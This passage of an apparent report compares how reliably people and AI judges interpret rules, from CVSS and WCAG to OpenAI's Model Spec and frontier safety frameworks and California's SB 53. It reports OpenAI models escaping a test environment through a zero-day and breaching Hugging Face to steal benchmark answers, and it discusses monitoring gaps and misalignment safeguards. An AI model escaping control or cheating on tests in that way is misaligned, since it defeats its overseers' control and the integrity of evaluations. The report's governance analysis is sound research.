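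The raters also had advantages that practitioners often lack. They worked through two practice examples first, all used the same rubric, and were told how the payment system was set up. The study therefore can't show whether version 4.0 itself is clearer, only that people can rate AI security threats fairly consistently once someone has defined the system and the threat. With a broader risk, such as a chatbot's effect on users' mental health, much of the disagreement would probably be about those definitions.

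### Setting priorities and blocking a release

About three quarters of the participants in the survey by Wunder and colleagues agreed that CVSS is useful, even though an overwhelming majority agreed that scores differ depending on who calculates them. One participant called it "the best measure we have as an industry for communicating severity of issues". Another wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring."

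These views are reasonable if the score is meant to organize a discussion. Two analysts who choose different values for Scope can see exactly where they disagree and look up the guidance. A team that uses scores to order 500 repairs can also tolerate some errors, because a flaw ranked too low will often still get fixed, and new information can move it up.

Disagreement between analysts matters more when a rating triggers a legal duty or blocks a release. Suppose a contract forbids a company to ship software with a known Critical flaw, and two analysts independently assess the Chrome flaw. They agree on everything except possibly Scope, where each has a 60% chance of choosing "unchanged". The chance that they choose differently is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. In nearly half of such cases, the release would depend on which analyst the company asked. A company that wanted to ship could also ask both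 analysts and use the lower rating.

NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", and FIRST warns against using the base score alone to assess risk, because it leaves out the current threat and where the software runs. Even so, 56% of the survey's participants said their organizations use CVSS in risk assessment, and Zhang and colleagues write that government mandates and payment-card security rules, among other things, rely on the NVD's data.

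An organization that needs a trigger can at least show the choices behind a rating. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish the individual metric values with it. A reviewer who sees 9.6 for the Chrome flaw can therefore trace the Critical label to the answer on Scope and challenge that answer, which a bare rating of "high" would not allow.

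## Judging whether a requirement has been met

Two people who judge whether the same system meets a requirement can reach opposite verdicts for at least three reasons. One of them may have missed something through carelessness or lack of skill. They may have had different evidence, as New York's hiring auditors did when they calculated the same ratio from different kinds of data. Or they may have read the requirement differently. Clearer wording helps mainly with the third, so a count of disagreements is hard to act on unless the study also gives some idea of their causes.

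### Web accessibility criteria

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) set out how to make websites usable by people with disabilities, such as blind people who use software that reads pages aloud. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published version 2.0 in 2008 with 61 "success criteria", each of which it intended to be testable. A criterion was testable under W3C's 2003 definition, quoted in List Apart's *Testability Costs Too Much*, if an algorithm could determine with complete reliability whether it had been met, or if W3C believed that at least 80% of "knowledgeable human evaluators" would reach the same verdict.

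The drafters could satisfy this definition without running a trial, because they only had to believe that people would agree. The target is also lower than it sounds. If 80% of evaluators pass a page and 20% fail it, two evaluators chosen at random will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2010), in *Testability and Validity of WCAG 2.0*, tested whether evaluators agree on which web accessibility criteria a page meets. They had 22 experts, who were published researchers and professional consultants, and 27 students with 14 hours of training apply the criteria to real pages from Facebook, IMDb, Bloomberg and Scientific American. About half of the criteria fell short of 80% agreement among the experts, and only 19 of the 61 reached it consistently. Some invited experts refused to take part because they thought certain criteria were too subjective.

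The same researchers reported a fuller analysis in *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?* (2012), with 25 experienced evaluators and 27 trained novices. Among the experienced evaluators, only five criteria reached 80% agreement on all four pages, and nine did not reach it on any. On average, 73% of these evaluators chose the most common verdict.

The novices agreed with each other as often as the experienced evaluators did, although the 2010 paper had put their agreement 6% lower. They were clearly less accurate. In 2010, 42% of the problems that the students reported were not real, compared with 20% for the experts. (A problem counted as real if most experts reported it, so an expert who was right against the majority scored as wrong.)

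If people disagreed mainly because they lacked skill, the experts should have agreed with each other much more than students with 14 hours of training did. But experts can be careless too, and the participants chose their own testing tools, so some may have seen evidence that others did not.

Alonso, Fuertes and colleagues (2010), in *On the Testability of WCAG 2.0 for Beginners*, looked more directly for the causes of disagreement. They had 17 students on a one-week course judge a university's home page against the 25 most basic criteria. Only eight criteria reached 80% agreement. The researchers attributed the disagreement to students' understanding of the text for seven criteria, to missing technical knowledge for four, and to too little time or effort for another seven, so clearer wording might have helped with fewer than half of these. This breakdown depends on the researchers' judgment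 of why students went wrong. Inexperience was not the whole problem, though, because the two instructors had initially agreed on only 13 of the 25 criteria.

### Which criteria failed

In the 2010 study, experts agreed reliably on whether a page declares its language and whether people can operate it with a keyboard, but not on whether it meets the criteria for color and time limits.

An evaluator can check whether a page specifies its language by finding one line in the page's code. The color criterion says that a page must not use color as the only way to convey information. This is worded plainly, but the evaluator has to find each place where color conveys information and decide whether something else, such as an underline, conveys the same thing.

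Other troublesome criteria depend on what a visitor would understand. Alonso and colleagues' students had difficulty with the criterion that a link's purpose be clear in context, as had participants in a comparable study by Brajnik. WebAIM, a web accessibility organization, raised a similar objection to a requirement that an image's text description give "equivalent information". For a sales chart, one evaluator might accept "Sales rose in 2025", while another might want every figure.

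Evaluators also have to turn many small findings into one verdict. In a message to a W3C mailing list, the accessibility tester Detlev Fischer gave the example of an unclearly described sponsor's logo in a page's footer. One tester could fail the whole page because of it, and another could think that unfair. Fischer wrote that testers often disagreed even when they all followed the same detailed rating instructions.

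*Measuring and comparing the reliability of the structured walkthrough evaluation method* reports reliability for 15 checks that came with testing steps. Six practitioners, each with more than ten years' experience, reached 76% reliability, and 28 students reached 65%, so even the experienced practitioners disagreed considerably. The websites and checks were different from those in Brajnik's studies, so these figures don't show how much the testing steps helped.

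### Discussion between evaluators

Discussion can catch oversights that rewording a requirement would not prevent. For *Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations* (2016), Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues had 20 novices judge a web page alone, then meet in pairs to reach a joint verdict. Agreement rose by about 10%, and the pairs found 8% more of the real problems than individuals.

The pairs still missed 35% of the real problems. In the earlier study, the merged lists of two novices who never spoke to each other missed only 22%. The comparison is rough because the participants were different, but it suggests that companies should let reviewers talk if they want consistent verdicts, and keep them apart and merge their lists if they want to find as many problems as possible.

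### What W3C changed

W3C kept nearly all of the existing criteria's text when it added new criteria in versions 2.1 (2018) and 2.2 (2023). David MacDonald, who took part in the drafting, recalled on a W3C mailing list that the group had replaced the 80% figure, "8 of 10 testers," with "most testers" because the number seemed too prescriptive. He could not find even the softer version in the final documents.

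W3C's *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0* gives evaluators a common process, intended to produce "more comparable results" without changing any requirement. W3C's draft of WCAG 3.0 includes "assertions" alongside requirements. In an assertion, an organization states that it followed a procedure, such as testing its site with disabled users. A reviewer can more easily check whether the testing happened than whether a page is clear, but a site that has been tested can still be hard to use.

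### Three AI models judge 5,000 responses

AI developers write similar criteria for their models' behavior. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is a long public document on how its models should respond to users. Researchers can test such a document by having other AI models judge responses against it, which is far cheaper than hiring experts.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, gave three models the full Model Spec and 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models. Each of the three classed every response as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the researchers counted non-compliant and ambiguous responses as problematic. The problematic share was 48.1% with Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge, 36.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35.5% with o3.

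Claude was stricter overall, but that explains only part of the disagreement. If the judges differed only in strictness, a lenient judge would never flag a response that a stricter one had passed. The published rates make it possible to work out how often this happened:

| Pair of judges | Same verdict | Only the first flagged it | Only the second flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and o3 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
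| Claude and Gemini | 72.4% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| o3 and Gemini | 76.8% | 11.1% | 12.1% |

The judges o3 and Gemini flagged almost the same share of responses but disagreed about nearly a quarter of them. Average agreement across the three pairs of judges was 72%, and chance would have produced about 52%. Kappa was therefore (0.722 − 0.520) / (1 − 0.520), or 0.42.

In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. The OpenAI model gave a detailed outline without either topic. The judge o3 passed the response because everything in it was correct and it gently mentioned the value of a well-rounded education. Claude failed it because the Model Spec requires factual accuracy and reliability, and the outline deliberately omitted well-established science. Both judges noticed the omission but disagreed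 about whether a rule on accuracy covers what a response leaves out. OpenAI could settle that question by adding a sentence to the Model Spec.

All three judges had the same documents, so missing evidence can't explain these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues examined the judges' written reasoning and report that most disagreements came from different interpretations rather than oversight. They give no count, however, and a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its verdict. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes one of the judges and competes with OpenAI. The judges are 2025 models, and newer ones may agree more.

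### Using conflicting answers to find unclear rules

Zhang and colleagues also used disagreements between models to find the passages that needed revision. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as doing what the user asks and protecting the user's business. Twelve models answered each request. Another model scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it). The researchers used the standard deviation of the scores to measure how far the answers diverged.

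Researchers reasoned that because OpenAI's models had all trained on one Model Spec, the text might have given unclear guidance where their answers diverged. If the answers were very different and the judges rejected all of them, the fault was more likely to be in the rules. The judges, by majority vote, rejected all five OpenAI models' answers for 0.7% of requests with low divergence between those models and 9.7% of requests with high divergence.

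The researchers then read some of these cases to see which rules had clashed. In one, a user asked for information that had legitimate research uses but could also be dangerous. Refusing would violate the rule to "assume best intentions", and answering would violate the safety rules. Other cases revealed a gap in the Model Spec. All five models rightly refused to explain how to build a firearm from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges passed every answer because the Model Spec didn't specify whether a bare refusal was good enough.

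A difficult request could produce both conflicting answers and failures even if the rules were clear, and the smaller models may make more mistakes. The count also depends heavily on the judges, rising from 9.7% to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to reject an answer. Divergence is therefore more useful for choosing which passages to reread than for counting how many are faulty.

### Rewriting rules with methods from law

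He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of interpretation more cleanly in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted 56 rules from the "constitution", or list of principles, that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Five openly available models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of them. The models may have disagreed partly because it is unclear what that rule requires of an answer about, say, a spreadsheet.

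The researchers then used one model and changed only its instructions for interpreting the rule. They wrote 12 strategies based on the principles that American judges use to interpret statutes. Under the "narrow" strategy, the model had to apply the ordinary meaning of the words and ignore their purpose. Under the "broad" one, it had to interpret the rule by what a reasonable person writing it would have wanted to achieve. Because the model and the conversation stayed the same, differences in skill or evidence could not explain a change of verdict.

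They measured disagreement between the 12 readings with entropy. If *p* is the share of readings under which a response complies, then:

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 0 if all 12 readings give the same verdict, about 0.41 if one dissents, and 1 if they split evenly. He and colleagues took five rules with high entropy, had another model propose new wordings, and kept versions that reduced disagreement. They then tested these on 5,000 new conversations:

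| Original rule (shortened) | Rewritten rule (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
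| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Entropy fell by between 72% and 95%, a large effect for such small edits. The first rule shows how this could happen. A literal reader could fail a soup recipe because it does nothing to "discourage and oppose" torture, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would pass it. Both would agree that the recipe doesn't promote torture.

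But the new rule is also less strict. A neutral description of how to torture someone arguably breaks the original rule but might pass the new one. Most of the seven people who compared the selected versions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, although He and colleagues acknowledge that the edits can change it. Low entropy doesn't prove that a rule is good, since a rule that every response passes would score 0, the best possible score.

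He and colleagues also left the text unchanged and told all five models to use the same reading strategy. This usually reduced disagreement, but which strategies worked depended on the rule. Only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

### People and models as judges

The results from Zhang's and He's teams show that a text can be read in several ways, but not how engineers would read it. An engineer knows the product, can ask a colleague what a rule is for, and may have a manager who wants a particular answer. Models trained on similar data may also share a misreading that an engineer would notice.

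*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an audit of how well 16 models follow published behavior rules, included a small check against human judgment. Three paid annotators each judged whether 60 responses complied with rules from the Model Spec. Kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02, so two of the three pairs agreed about as often as chance would predict. Kappa between annotators and model judges ranged from −0.09 to 0.34.

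Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low kappa values to most responses being compliant, an instance of the kappa paradox. They emphasize that, on average, annotators agreed with the models at least as well as with each other, but this is weak evidence for the models if the annotators barely agreed among themselves. One annotator had a kappa close to zero with almost everyone, human or model, and may have been careless or may have read the rules in an unusual way. The study did not check which. Its annotators were also crowdworkers, not engineers.

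In another part of the audit, the judges agreed, but the rule was the problem. The Model Spec told models to help prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice "without detailing what the advice should be used for". A user wrote that a friend was unconscious beside a pool, that an ambulance was on its way, and that nobody there knew how to do CPR. Three models gave step-by-step instructions, and every judge marked all three responses non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had followed the rule's narrow wording and missed its purpose. Looking for disagreement between judges would not have revealed this problem.

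## How frontier AI companies decide that a threshold has been crossed

The companies that train the most capable models publish their own safety rules in frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A typical rule specifies a dangerous capability, a test for it, the safeguard the company must have in place if the model has it, and who decides whether the threshold has been crossed. Researchers can give any judge OpenAI's Model Spec and a batch of responses to assess, but outsiders usually see only a company's summary of its evidence for a threshold decision, so they mostly argue about what the rule means.

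### From test scores to a verdict

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too.

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests, which the company describes as proxies, and compare the scores with "indicative thresholds" set in advance. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper work such as testing by experts. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether these "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

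The verdict depends only partly on the scores, because it also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is reasonable because a test can have a bug or miss a skill that matters. But two groups could follow the document faithfully, see the same scores and reach different verdicts.

The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. This leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without the group. The board can reverse a decision. The framework therefore specifies who decides, which many of the checklists and laws do not, but everyone it names works for OpenAI or sits on its board. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, whose staff do the underlying work, in July 2026.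 OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Terms that lack a test

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, compares how four companies have applied their frameworks. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused several of these companies of breaking their promises. The wording of the rules shows where such accusations can start:

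| Rule | Operative wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High cyber capability | Automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | How well defended a target must be |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber capability | Exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" | How many systems, and which kinds of flaw |
| OpenAI, safeguards | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | How much risk may remain |
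| Google, when to run new evaluations | "Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | How large an increase must be |
| xAI, limit on deployment | No deployment if the model lies more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK | Which models the limit covers |

Google's wording came into question in February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests before the launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. A gain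 of 53.5 percentage points is "material" on any ordinary reading, but Google's first answer depended on whether a new mode of an existing model needs its own evaluation.

xAI's rule has a number in it, and people still disagreed about it. One week after publishing the limit of 50%, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. The company's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. As with New York's hiring audits, a precise formula left room to argue about scope.

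Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguard was ready. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version had created strong pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy California law. According to Gallagher, this document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. If so, an auditor could put a model in the right tier but would have no required safeguards to check.

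### How GPT-5.3-Codex came to be "High"

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, its safety report on a new coding model. The model's launch was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each one required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose one test for each skill.

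The model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level hacking puzzles. It succeeded 90% of the time on CVE-Bench, where models try to break into web applications with real flaws, compared with 87% for the older model. It passed 12 of 15 scenarios on the Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks, compared with eight for the older model.

These results depend on how OpenAI defined a pass. A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). This rule makes sense for detecting danger, since an attacker can also keep trying, but a team that required eight successes would report that the same model was much weaker.

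OpenAI had found that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency, which CVE-Bench tested. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference between 87% and 90% is about three successes in 102 runs. The improvement on the Cyber Range was larger, but on CVE-Bench the model that qualified scored only slightly higher than the one that fell short.

OpenAI considered good results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient to show that the model had reached High, partly because its simulated networks lacked the active defenses of a hardened target. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI still decided that it "cannot rule out" High capability and applied the cyber safeguards as a precaution, without claiming that the model had reached High.

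### The disputed clause

The framework attaches several safeguards to High cyber capability. One of them concerns misalignment, meaning that a model acts against what its developers intended, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The dispute was about whether this safeguard also depends on "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Four passages bear on it:

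| Where | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Framework, list of safeguards for High cyber capability | For "large-scale internal deployment", OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment that meet its High standard |
| Framework, description of the risk, in the neighboring column | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its ability to manage all other risks |
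| Framework, entry on long-range autonomy | If a model is High or Critical in any area, require a safeguards report on misalignment |
| System card for GPT-5.3-Codex | The safeguards are needed when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

The Midas Project argued that the High rating required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had released the model without them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the group said that OpenAI might have broken the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was confident it had complied. OpenAI said the model had not shown long-range autonomy "based on proxy evaluations and confirmed by internal expert judgments", including those of the Safety Advisory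 Group. In the system card, OpenAI had already called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, and reported that Steven Adler had also examined OpenAI's explanation and found it unconvincing. Mowshowitz acknowledged that SB 53 has the awkward side effect of punishing a company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them.

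The critics have the stronger argument about the wording, because the requirement itself contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading is still possible, because the column of safeguards is headed "risk-specific", and the only risk in that row that comes from a model acting against its developers involves autonomy. Someone who interprets the requirement by its purpose could therefore apply the condition from one column to the next. In a study by He and colleagues, one model produced the same kind of split when told to interpret a rule first narrowly and then broadly.

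The entry on long-range autonomy could apply only to models that have this autonomy, or to every model that is High in any category. On the second reading, the models OpenAI was already treating as High in biology would also have needed a misalignment report.

Four outside readers (the Midas Project, Calvin, Mowshowitz and Adler) rejected OpenAI's reading of the clause, but their agreement is only weak evidence that the clause is clear. Mowshowitz had read what the others wrote, so the four readings were not independent, and anyone who found the clause confusing had less reason to post about it.

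### Who has to prove what

Autonomy matters on either reading of the requirement. An appendix to the framework lists claims that OpenAI could use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough, including that the model cannot act autonomously, as shown by evaluations. OpenAI could therefore have accepted the critics' reading and tried to meet the requirement by showing that the model lacked autonomy.

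The two readings lead to different results when the evidence is unclear. If autonomy is a condition, the safeguards do not apply until someone finds that the model has it. If lack of autonomy is one way to satisfy the requirement, OpenAI has to demonstrate that lack in a report that the Safety Advisory Group reviews. This would have been difficult because, as OpenAI acknowledged, it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench. OpenAI had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

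The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI's cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But the failures on Irregular's multi-stage attacks were evidence against it. In some of Irregular's other tests, the model stopped early, often because it gave up or asked for hints despite its instructions.

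OpenAI handled two doubts about the same model in opposite ways. It could not rule out High cyber capability, so it acted as if the model had it. It also had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy, but it relied on proxies and staff judgment and acted as if the model lacked it. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should have assumed the capability was present in both cases. The framework has no general rule for doubtful cases, so OpenAI's staff had to choose a rule each time.

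Staff judgment was also an issue at Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's Noam Brown called that decision ad hoc but credited Anthropic for being open about it. Calvin asked why the same criticism did not apply "with at least equal force" to OpenAI's verdict on autonomy.

### The Hugging Face breach

In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The argument resumed in July 2026, after two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a test environment. They used a zero-day, a previously undiscovered flaw, to reach the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

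*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asking where the safeguards were now that a model "clearly has long-range autonomy". The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. They were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the breach doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about that model in February.

The Hugging Face breach does show a weakness in safeguards that depend on judging what a model can do. Monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That same summer, OpenAI also described unwanted behavior that its existing evaluations had missed in another internal model, built to work alone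 for very long periods.

The breach also raised the question of whether OpenAI had a model at the Critical level, where its framework requires it to "halt further development". Johnston thought that a plain reading suggested it did. But he noted that the threshold requires zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" and that the flaws in the breach might not qualify. The phrase could mean that a model must be able to exploit flaws at every level, including the most severe, or that the severity of a flaw doesn't matter.

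OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* describes High as including models that can develop working zero-day exploits, so finding a zero-day is not enough to separate High from Critical. The boundary depends largely on the words "all", "many" and "hardened".

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI soon had to apply the Critical threshold to Astra, an upcoming model that played no part in the breach. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent.

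In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued smaller experiments. Whether this amounted to a halt in development depends on what counts as "development". The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which read literally means until it has written them down. OpenAI could also argue that the clause did not yet apply, because failing to rule out a capability is not the same as finding it.

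By September 1, OpenAI had changed its verdict, writing in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model "meets" the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of developing exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

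Even with examples this impressive, someone had to decide that they added up to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The decision was cautious in this case, since a Critical rating brought stricter duties. But OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, after concluding that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its evidence included a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework does not specify whether 91.5% is enough. OpenAI also relied on other protections, such as monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced cyber features.

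### What OpenAI has changed

Some of OpenAI's newer rules are easier to check. Under the August rules, if a monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An auditor could compare the time of the alert with the time of the pause. The rule also specifies what to do in case of doubt, which the framework did not do for autonomy. Applying the rule still takes some judgment, because the monitoring covers models "of Sol capability or higher" and someone has to decide which models those are.

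OpenAI also introduced an alignment check that a model like Astra must pass before internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This resembles the protection that the Midas Project said was missing in February, although OpenAI has not conceded that the old clause required it. The company said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but in September it was still quoting the Critical threshold from the April 2025 text. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, shows that OpenAI was also still working on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs.

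### What the laws leave to an auditor

SB 53 applies to AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, explains that these companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and describe how they protect their models from theft. They generally have 15 days to report incidents in which unauthorized access or loss of control causes harm, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also follow their frameworks and not mislead the public about compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

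New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise requires companies to publish frameworks and follow them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI places similar obligations on the companies that sign it. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028.

Because these laws leave most of the standards to the companies, auditors will have to interpret the companies' wording. In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would need to decide:

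- whether the company's own use of the model was a "large-scale internal deployment"
- whether the duty depended on long-range autonomy
- whether proxy tests and the opinions of staff could establish that the model lacked it
- whether the safeguards "sufficiently" reduced the risk

SB 53 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also define disaster differently. Nolan reports that SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The Preparedness Framework sets the bar for severe harm much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under the law but fall well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so safeguards sufficient under the framework might not be sufficient under the law.

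The outcome of an audit also depends on which document the auditor checks. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach but included practices that go beyond current legal requirements. In another dispute like the one in February, OpenAI might argue that the promise in question was one of these voluntary practices. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its own legal document, because the company designed it to be easy to satisfy.

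Gallagher wants an independent body to write the standards, like the one accountants have for financial reports. Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's open wording is a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define best practices. OpenAI, which lobbied against the bill in 2025, asked California in August 2026 to go further and require monitoring of models during training and testing.

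According to Gallagher's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, but that their effectiveness remained uncertain and external assessments of compliance were still limited. The cases above come from companies' documents, their public statements and their critics' replies. They show which arguments people made in public, but not whether members of the Safety Advisory Group disagreed about autonomy. Interviews with staff might reveal that, which is one reason to study the frontier labs, as Deng and colleagues suggested.

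Outsiders may soon see more of the evidence behind these decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes a procedure for resolving disputes. If OpenAI asked two of these groups to judge separately whether the same thresholds had been crossed, it could find out how often they agree.

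## Does more precise wording change what engineers do? The experiments

OpenAI has promised to clarify the wording behind the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but few researchers have tested experimentally whether clearer wording changes what engineers do. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among the 161 studies they reviewed, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary software, and much of it from students.

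Better wording could help people notice a duty they would otherwise overlook, carry it out, or check whether someone else has. Improving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. For example, an engineer can notice a rule that personal data must be "anonymized" and have no idea how to do it, and an engineer who anonymizes the data well may still leave nothing for an auditor to inspect.

### Asking for security

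If a website stores its users' passwords as plain text, anyone who steals the database can read them all. Developers should instead store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. They should also add a salt, a random string that gives two users with the same password different hashes, and choose a deliberately slow hash function so that attackers can't test guesses quickly.

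Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students a working day to write the user registration code for a social network. They told ten of the students to store the passwords securely, and seven of these ten at least hashed them. They told the other ten that the study was about the usability of Java tools, and none of these ten protected the passwords.

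Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. Five of the students who were not given the instruction used Spring, a set of programming tools with a built-in function for storing passwords safely. In interviews, all five could explain hashing in some depth, but none had used it. Another student realized something was missing only after reading a question about it in the exit questionnaire.

In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) extended the study to 40 students, including 18 of the original 20. Fourteen of the 20 students who were given the instruction tried to protect the passwords. Two of the 20 who weren't given it also tried, but both gave up.

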